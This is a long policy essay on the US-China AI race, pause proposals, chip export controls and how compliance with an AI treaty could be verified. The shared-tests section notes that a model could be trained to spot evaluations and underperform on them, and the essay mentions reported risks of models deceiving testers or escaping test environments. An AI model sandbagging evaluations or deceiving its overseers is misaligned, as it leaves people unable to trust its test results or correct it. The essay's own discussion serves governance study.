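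The past may be a poor guide if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because a lead of a few months could then grow instead of shrinking. This is the strongest argument that a decisive advantage is possible. But developers are also most likely to lose control of AI in this situation, and a country that can't control its most powerful system would gain little from its lead. Bauschard pointed out that Amodei fears this loss of control in one part of the essay and assumes obedient AI in another. Bauschard also cited a warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan, or against American AI itself, if it believed a permanent American lead was close. Belief in a decisive advantage could therefore cause a conflict even if it is false.

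The weakest claim is that any limit helps the rival. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes this claim in its title, while the Global Times called the essay Leavy criticizes a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. They can't both be right about the whole plan. The claim is reasonable if only one country slows down, but if the United States is eight months ahead and both countries stop for a year, it will still be eight months ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks opponents who answer every proposal for a mutual pause as though it were unilateral, and argues that China has the stronger reason to pause because it is losing the race. That is true if China expects to fall further behind, but if it expects to catch up, a mutual pause would keep it in second place.

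China's dependence on American technology also weakens the claim. If Chinese developers rely on copying American models, as the security agencies say, slower progress in the United States would slow them too. They could close much of the gap by copying, but to overtake they would need abilities they had developed themselves. American officials seldom draw this conclusion from their own accusation. Some limits also have little to do with the race, such as those that keep terrorist groups from getting help with a virus, which would benefit neither government.

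American companies have also had a commercial reason to repeat the claim. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg warning the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The warning may have been sincere, but it was also convenient for Facebook, which was then facing calls for regulation.

Whether both countries would refuse limits depends on what each expects the other to do. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. They vary the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Four outcomes are possible:

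| Outcome | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the country behind races to catch up |
| Preemption | Both race |

A larger advantage for the winner leaves fewer situations in which an agreement makes sense. So if victory is everything, as Trump and Bessent describe it, talks are least likely to work. The model also suggests that the country behind stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. A model this simple can't predict what Xi will do, but its result is a good reason to share evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing. According to the newspaper, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such evidence.

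The two governments have agreed to some limits, including Biden and Xi's understanding on nuclear weapons and, if Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, one on military AI. Rivals have limited weapons before. The United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, but left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. Whether anyone could detect a broken promise on AI is a separate difficulty.

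Rivalry explains well why neither government will agree to slow its best developers, but not why they would refuse a warning line or a ban on help with biological weapons. Shapira reports in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed arms control negotiators, expect no treaty unless a deadly accident frightens both leaders. Samm Sacks, the China specialist, wanted much less than a treaty. She said in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that Trump and Xi "just need to create political space" by acknowledging that AI is a risk to both countries.

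### Do chip controls make China more willing to negotiate?

Amodei's plan depends on the idea that China would have more reason to accept joint limits if it were short of chips. Bill Drexel raised this idea after the Bletchley Park summit.

Chinese experts describe the opposite effect. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing would want Washington to remove export controls and blacklistings if it wanted cooperation on AI, because talks on sensitive technology require political trust first, NDTV reported. Chinese officials have an interest in saying this whether or not it is true. But Beijing has also avoided the H200, a chip its own developers badly need, so it seems to care more about independence than about immediate progress. Offering better chips may therefore not win many concessions on safety.

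Events so far do not fully support either view. Washington tightened its chip controls two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, and China still attended. The security agencies published their accusations in September 2026, and the New York talks still took place that month. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the remote-access rule, though the dialogue's November round apparently did not. Controls have not stopped China from talking, but there is no sign that they have made it accept a limit it would otherwise have refused.

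They could hardly have done so yet, because Washington has never publicly offered to relax a chip control in return for a promise on AI safety. Trump has been willing to bargain over chips and tariffs, but mainly for money and rare earths. Bessent said after Shenzhen that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. As long as the controls are not up for negotiation, China can't get them removed by agreeing to anything, and its best response is to build its own chips.

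## Checking whether a rival keeps its promise

In September 2026 David Sacks, who advises Donald Trump on AI, dismissed a deal with China to slow the technology down. He argued on Fox News that the US could not check whether China kept such a promise, unlike in the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

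The distrust is mutual. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote before the Washington summit that substantive talks could begin only once the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies too. Any method of *verification* (checking that the other side keeps an agreement) would therefore have to work on American developers as well as Chinese ones.

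### Why AI is harder to check than nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce, radioactive and hard to make without a large specialised plant. An AI model, by contrast, is a set of files, and those of Kimi K3, one of the best Chinese models, would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Deleting one copy would not show whether others remain.

It is also hard to tell from outside a building whether the chips inside are being used to train a banned model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Inspectors could go inside, but they might then be able to copy the developer's model, which is the product itself. Missile inspections carry less of this risk, because an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one.

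AI has one physical bottleneck, its chips, and most proposals for verification start there. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts to work out what a full system would need. They considered only large-scale AI, which they defined as the use of thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to answer four questions:

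- Did the developer really do the computing it declared?
- Did that computing follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Does anyone have a data centre that they haven't declared?

A cheat needs to get past only one of these four questions, so the system is about as strong as its weakest answer. Baker and colleagues described six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle answer all four. One layer uses features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

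### Counting and locating chips

A chip register would record each AI chip as it leaves the factory and track it to a declared data centre. Inspectors would then check a random sample. Software could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km from the server.

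A register would detect someone moving thousands of new chips to a secret site. It would help less with tracking chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located the buildings housing only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A register would also miss chips made in China unless Beijing let inspectors into the factories.

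Knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it. A White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand, according to The Business Times' *The tough AI questions looming over the Trump-Xi summit*. Investigations also take a long time, even in friendly countries. US officials began investigating in 2024 Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. They have since visited its sites with Singapore's police, but the case was still open in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

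Chip locations are less sensitive than models or code. Disclosing the locations could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

The technology is fairly close to ready, but the politics are not. The White House recommended exploring location checks in July 2025, without settling how they would work or what they would cost, according to Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). Senators were still considering chip-tracking proposals in November 2026. These plans would only help Washington enforce its export controls, and would not give Beijing any information about chips in the United States.

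### How large a hidden training run could satellites catch?

A country can use satellites to look for undeclared data centres without its rival's permission. Large data centres stand out because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to identify. Those with 1,000 chips use the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

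How much training could someone do just below the 10-megawatt line? An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose it achieves 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴, and the run lasts 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Then 10,000 chips perform

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The hidden site would use a million chip-days, enough for a major model by the standards of 2024. Meta used about 885,000 chip-days in one 54-day stretch of training Llama 3, its largest model at the time, on 16,384 H100s.

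Whether this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two others set it at 10²⁷. The same arithmetic gives the number of H100s a violator would need to exceed each limit.

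| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to exceed it in 100 days | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | About 290 | Almost certainly not |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 2,900 | Not reliably |
| 10²⁷ operations | About 290,000 | Very probably |

A cheat could break the lowest limit by running about 80 chips for a year. Satellites are therefore close to useless for enforcing the strictest of these treaties, though they are quite good for enforcing the loosest.

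These figures assume nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A site with 100,000 chips would exceed even the 10²⁷ limit in just under ten months. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

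*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that power and cooling would be manageable for a data center hidden on the seabed, but repairs would not. Meta's Llama 3 cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and many such faults need someone to unplug a part or clean it. Teague and colleagues thought a rival that cheated would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

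### Recording what a data centre runs

Finding a data centre leaves the question of what its chips are doing. A check on one training run might go like this:

1. The developer keeps a record of the run, including its code, its data and copies of the model saved along the way.
2. Devices on the cables log a random sample of the traffic between machines, while meters measure how much power the chips draw.
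3. Computers that both sides trust repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and compare the results with the saved copies.
4. Inspectors learn only whether the record holds up.

Comparing a data centre's power use with its declared work could expose a false record or a second, secret run on the same chips. It can't find an undeclared data centre, and a cheat could hide a small share of the computing within the measurements' margin of error.

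The trusted computers are sensitive because the developer's most valuable secrets pass through them. Baker and colleagues suggest having the inspecting side supply and operate the computers while the developer's side controls the room and everything that leaves it. Each side could then guard against the cheating it fears most.

The AI chips themselves could instead sign a certificate of what they computed. This would give the clearest view, but the signatures can be trusted only if the chips are secure, and chip security has a poor record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Each government would also have to trust chips that the other's companies might have designed. If the security features proved flawed, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion by the paper's estimate.

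Newer work tries to reduce the equipment needed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway where a data centre connects to the outside world, instead of a device on every chip, but the design is only schematic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness: power monitoring is available now, while metering inside chips and mathematical proof of how a model was trained are still in research and development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that checks on data centres could work "within a few years" if governments made a serious effort.

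### On-site inspection

Inspectors can count chips, look for hidden rooms, check cameras and meters for tampering, and visit buildings that look suspicious. They can't see what the chips computed last month, and they won't visit a site that nobody suspects.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warned that inspectors might learn which hardware a rival uses, where it is vulnerable and how the building they inspect is protected. Nuclear inspections pose a similar risk, which hosts manage by accompanying inspectors everywhere.

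Of the technical proposals, this one requires the least new technology. It mostly depends on consent, and even that may not be enough. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member can't refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no member has ever used this right. Demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation, which governments may be reluctant to make against a power they trade with.

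Neither country has much experience with outside inspection of AI laboratories, even at home. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service, but the rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Dario Amodei has promised evaluators such access at Anthropic. Admitting an evaluator the company chooses is very different from admitting a Chinese official, but it would at least show what an inspector needs to see.

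### Shared tests of models

Both countries could agree on a set of tests, such as one for whether a model helps a novice make a dangerous virus, and run them on their own models or each other's. The tests would detect a dangerous ability in a model that a developer submits, but would miss any model the developer keeps back. A dishonest developer could also train its model to recognise the tests and perform badly on them.

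The tests themselves can be sensitive. A good test of hacking or weapons knowledge reveals something about what the testers know. Testers also have to draw out a model's best performance, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that the techniques for doing this can also improve models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products.

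Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a partial solution with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. They used secure hardware features to run a test in which the tester didn't see the model and the developer didn't see the questions. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions of these features.

Ordinary tests are ready, but it isn't clear who would run them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that neither government has a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. That is an obstacle to Bessent's plan for the two sides to exchange testing practices.

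### Reports from insiders

Large AI projects involve a lot of people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Anyone working on a secret project might tell an inspector about it, reveal it by accident in an interview or talk to a foreign spy. Insiders could also reveal cheating that no monitoring device would catch, such as tampering with the devices.

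Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but don't know how well they would work. Scher suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Employees in both countries could face prison for revealing a state secret, and money may not persuade them to take that risk. Asylum is also of limited use to an employee who can't leave the country. A small, loyal team could keep quiet for years, and teams will probably shrink as AI does more of the research. To limit what a rival learns, the two governments would have to agree on a narrow list of questions that employees may answer.

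Countries can spy on each other without an agreement. If the United States and China signed a deal tomorrow, their intelligence agencies would probably do most of the checking at first. But an agency can rarely publish its evidence without exposing its source, so other countries would have to trust its conclusions.

### What rivals can do without verification

Some promises don't need checking because each country benefits from keeping them whatever the other does. A promise to stop criminals from stealing model files is one example, and a promise to share a safety device can be another. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. The reasoning behind the planned incident channel is similar.

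Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 that included Yoshua Bengio, asked which kinds of safety research rivals could safely do together. They judged four areas of research against four dangers: the work might advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

Shared procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or guidance on company safety frameworks, looked less risky because they mostly record what both sides already know. So did research on verification, which usually confirms a claim without adding to what a model can do. Shared infrastructure and model tests looked riskier. A computing cluster built for safety research can also be used to train other models, and a test of hacking ability may contain secret hacking techniques. These are judgments rather than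 measurements, but they suggest that American and Chinese engineers could start by building and attacking a prototype monitoring device together, long before their governments agree on what it should monitor.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground between the two countries. Working in the original languages, they read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars, sorted 430 passages by subject, and judged how far the two sides agreed.

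| Agreement | On risks | On ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions or that nobody can explain | Testing models; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
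| Weak | Privacy | Disclosing information; controls on inputs such as chips and data; risk assessments; liability; trial schemes |

They recommended that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from criminals and terrorists, and leave ordinary product safety to technical standards bodies. However, the governments agreed least on disclosure and control of inputs, which verification would depend on most.

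The label "moderate" can also obscure large differences. A state-backed Chinese safety test covered hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, whereas the American documents addressed whether a model would make a weapon easier to build.

The study is also dated, because its documents were collected in April 2024 and much of the American material comes from an executive order by Joe Biden that Trump has since cancelled. China has moved closer to the concerns the US had at that time. The Indian Express reported that the newest version of China's national AI safety guidance mentions models that deceive their testers, escape from test environments or improve themselves.

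In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that the official talks cover only technical practices, without negotiating limits or discussing export controls or open-source policy. These exclusions would make the talks easier to hold, but open release is one of the main things that could defeat an agreement on misuse.

### Promises that end when a model is released

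Suppose China and the United States agree that their developers will stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. The developer of a closed model can keep that promise after release. But neither the developer of an open-weight model nor its government can control, recall or update downloaded copies, even if both made the promise sincerely.

Verification offers little help with AI systems that run on few chips. The methods that Baker and colleagues studied are meant to detect thousands of chips working for months, but even Kimi K3 needs only about 64 chips to run. Checking such small systems everywhere would mean monitoring universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

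Open release makes one kind of checking easier, because anyone can download the model and test it without Beijing's permission, as the US government did with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. With a closed model, outsiders see only what the developer chooses to offer. After a bad open release, rivals could prove very quickly that someone had broken the rule, but they couldn't undo the release. An agreement on open models would therefore have to concentrate on the time before release. It would set which tests a developer must run, which results would bar it from publishing the weights, and perhaps how long others get to prepare defences.

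Such a rule would burden China more, so Beijing would probably want something in return, such as limits on what American companies do with powerful models they never release. Compliance with those limits would be much harder to check.

### The case that checking will never be good enough

Verification gets harder every year, which is a better argument for sceptics than today's lack of equipment. Scher, who supports a halt to frontier development, cites a study of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, an amount he calls "effectively undetectable". Better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less computing, so a dangerous model that needs 10,000 chips today might need 1,000 in a few years. Satellites would then be unable to spot the site. Automated researchers can also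 be copied and, unlike human researchers, don't need asylum.

A strict agreement also makes cheating more valuable, because even a modest secret project could take the lead if everyone else has stopped. On this view, a treaty would give a country that cheats an advantage over one that obeys it, which is roughly what Sacks meant by handing "the whole ball game to China".

This is a strong argument against a permanent halt, and Baker and colleagues largely accept it. They doubt that any system could hold a fixed limit forever, and see verification as a way to watch the frontier while others prepare defences. The argument is weaker against a temporary limit on only the largest training runs. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so a secret project would still need a lot of chips to find out which ones work there. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, a hidden site with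 10,000 chips would take about eight years to complete a training run as large as those everyone else could do openly.

A more immediate difficulty is that checks on data centres are at least a few years away, which may be too late if Amodei is right about how soon AI agents could become dangerous. Very little money has gone into developing these checks. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading type of monitoring hardware, and expected another $2–10 million for similar work in 2025. These sums are tiny compared with what American companies are spending on the data centres the hardware would monitor. Sacks is right that Washington couldn't verify a general slowdown today, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has seriously tried to build the means to do so.
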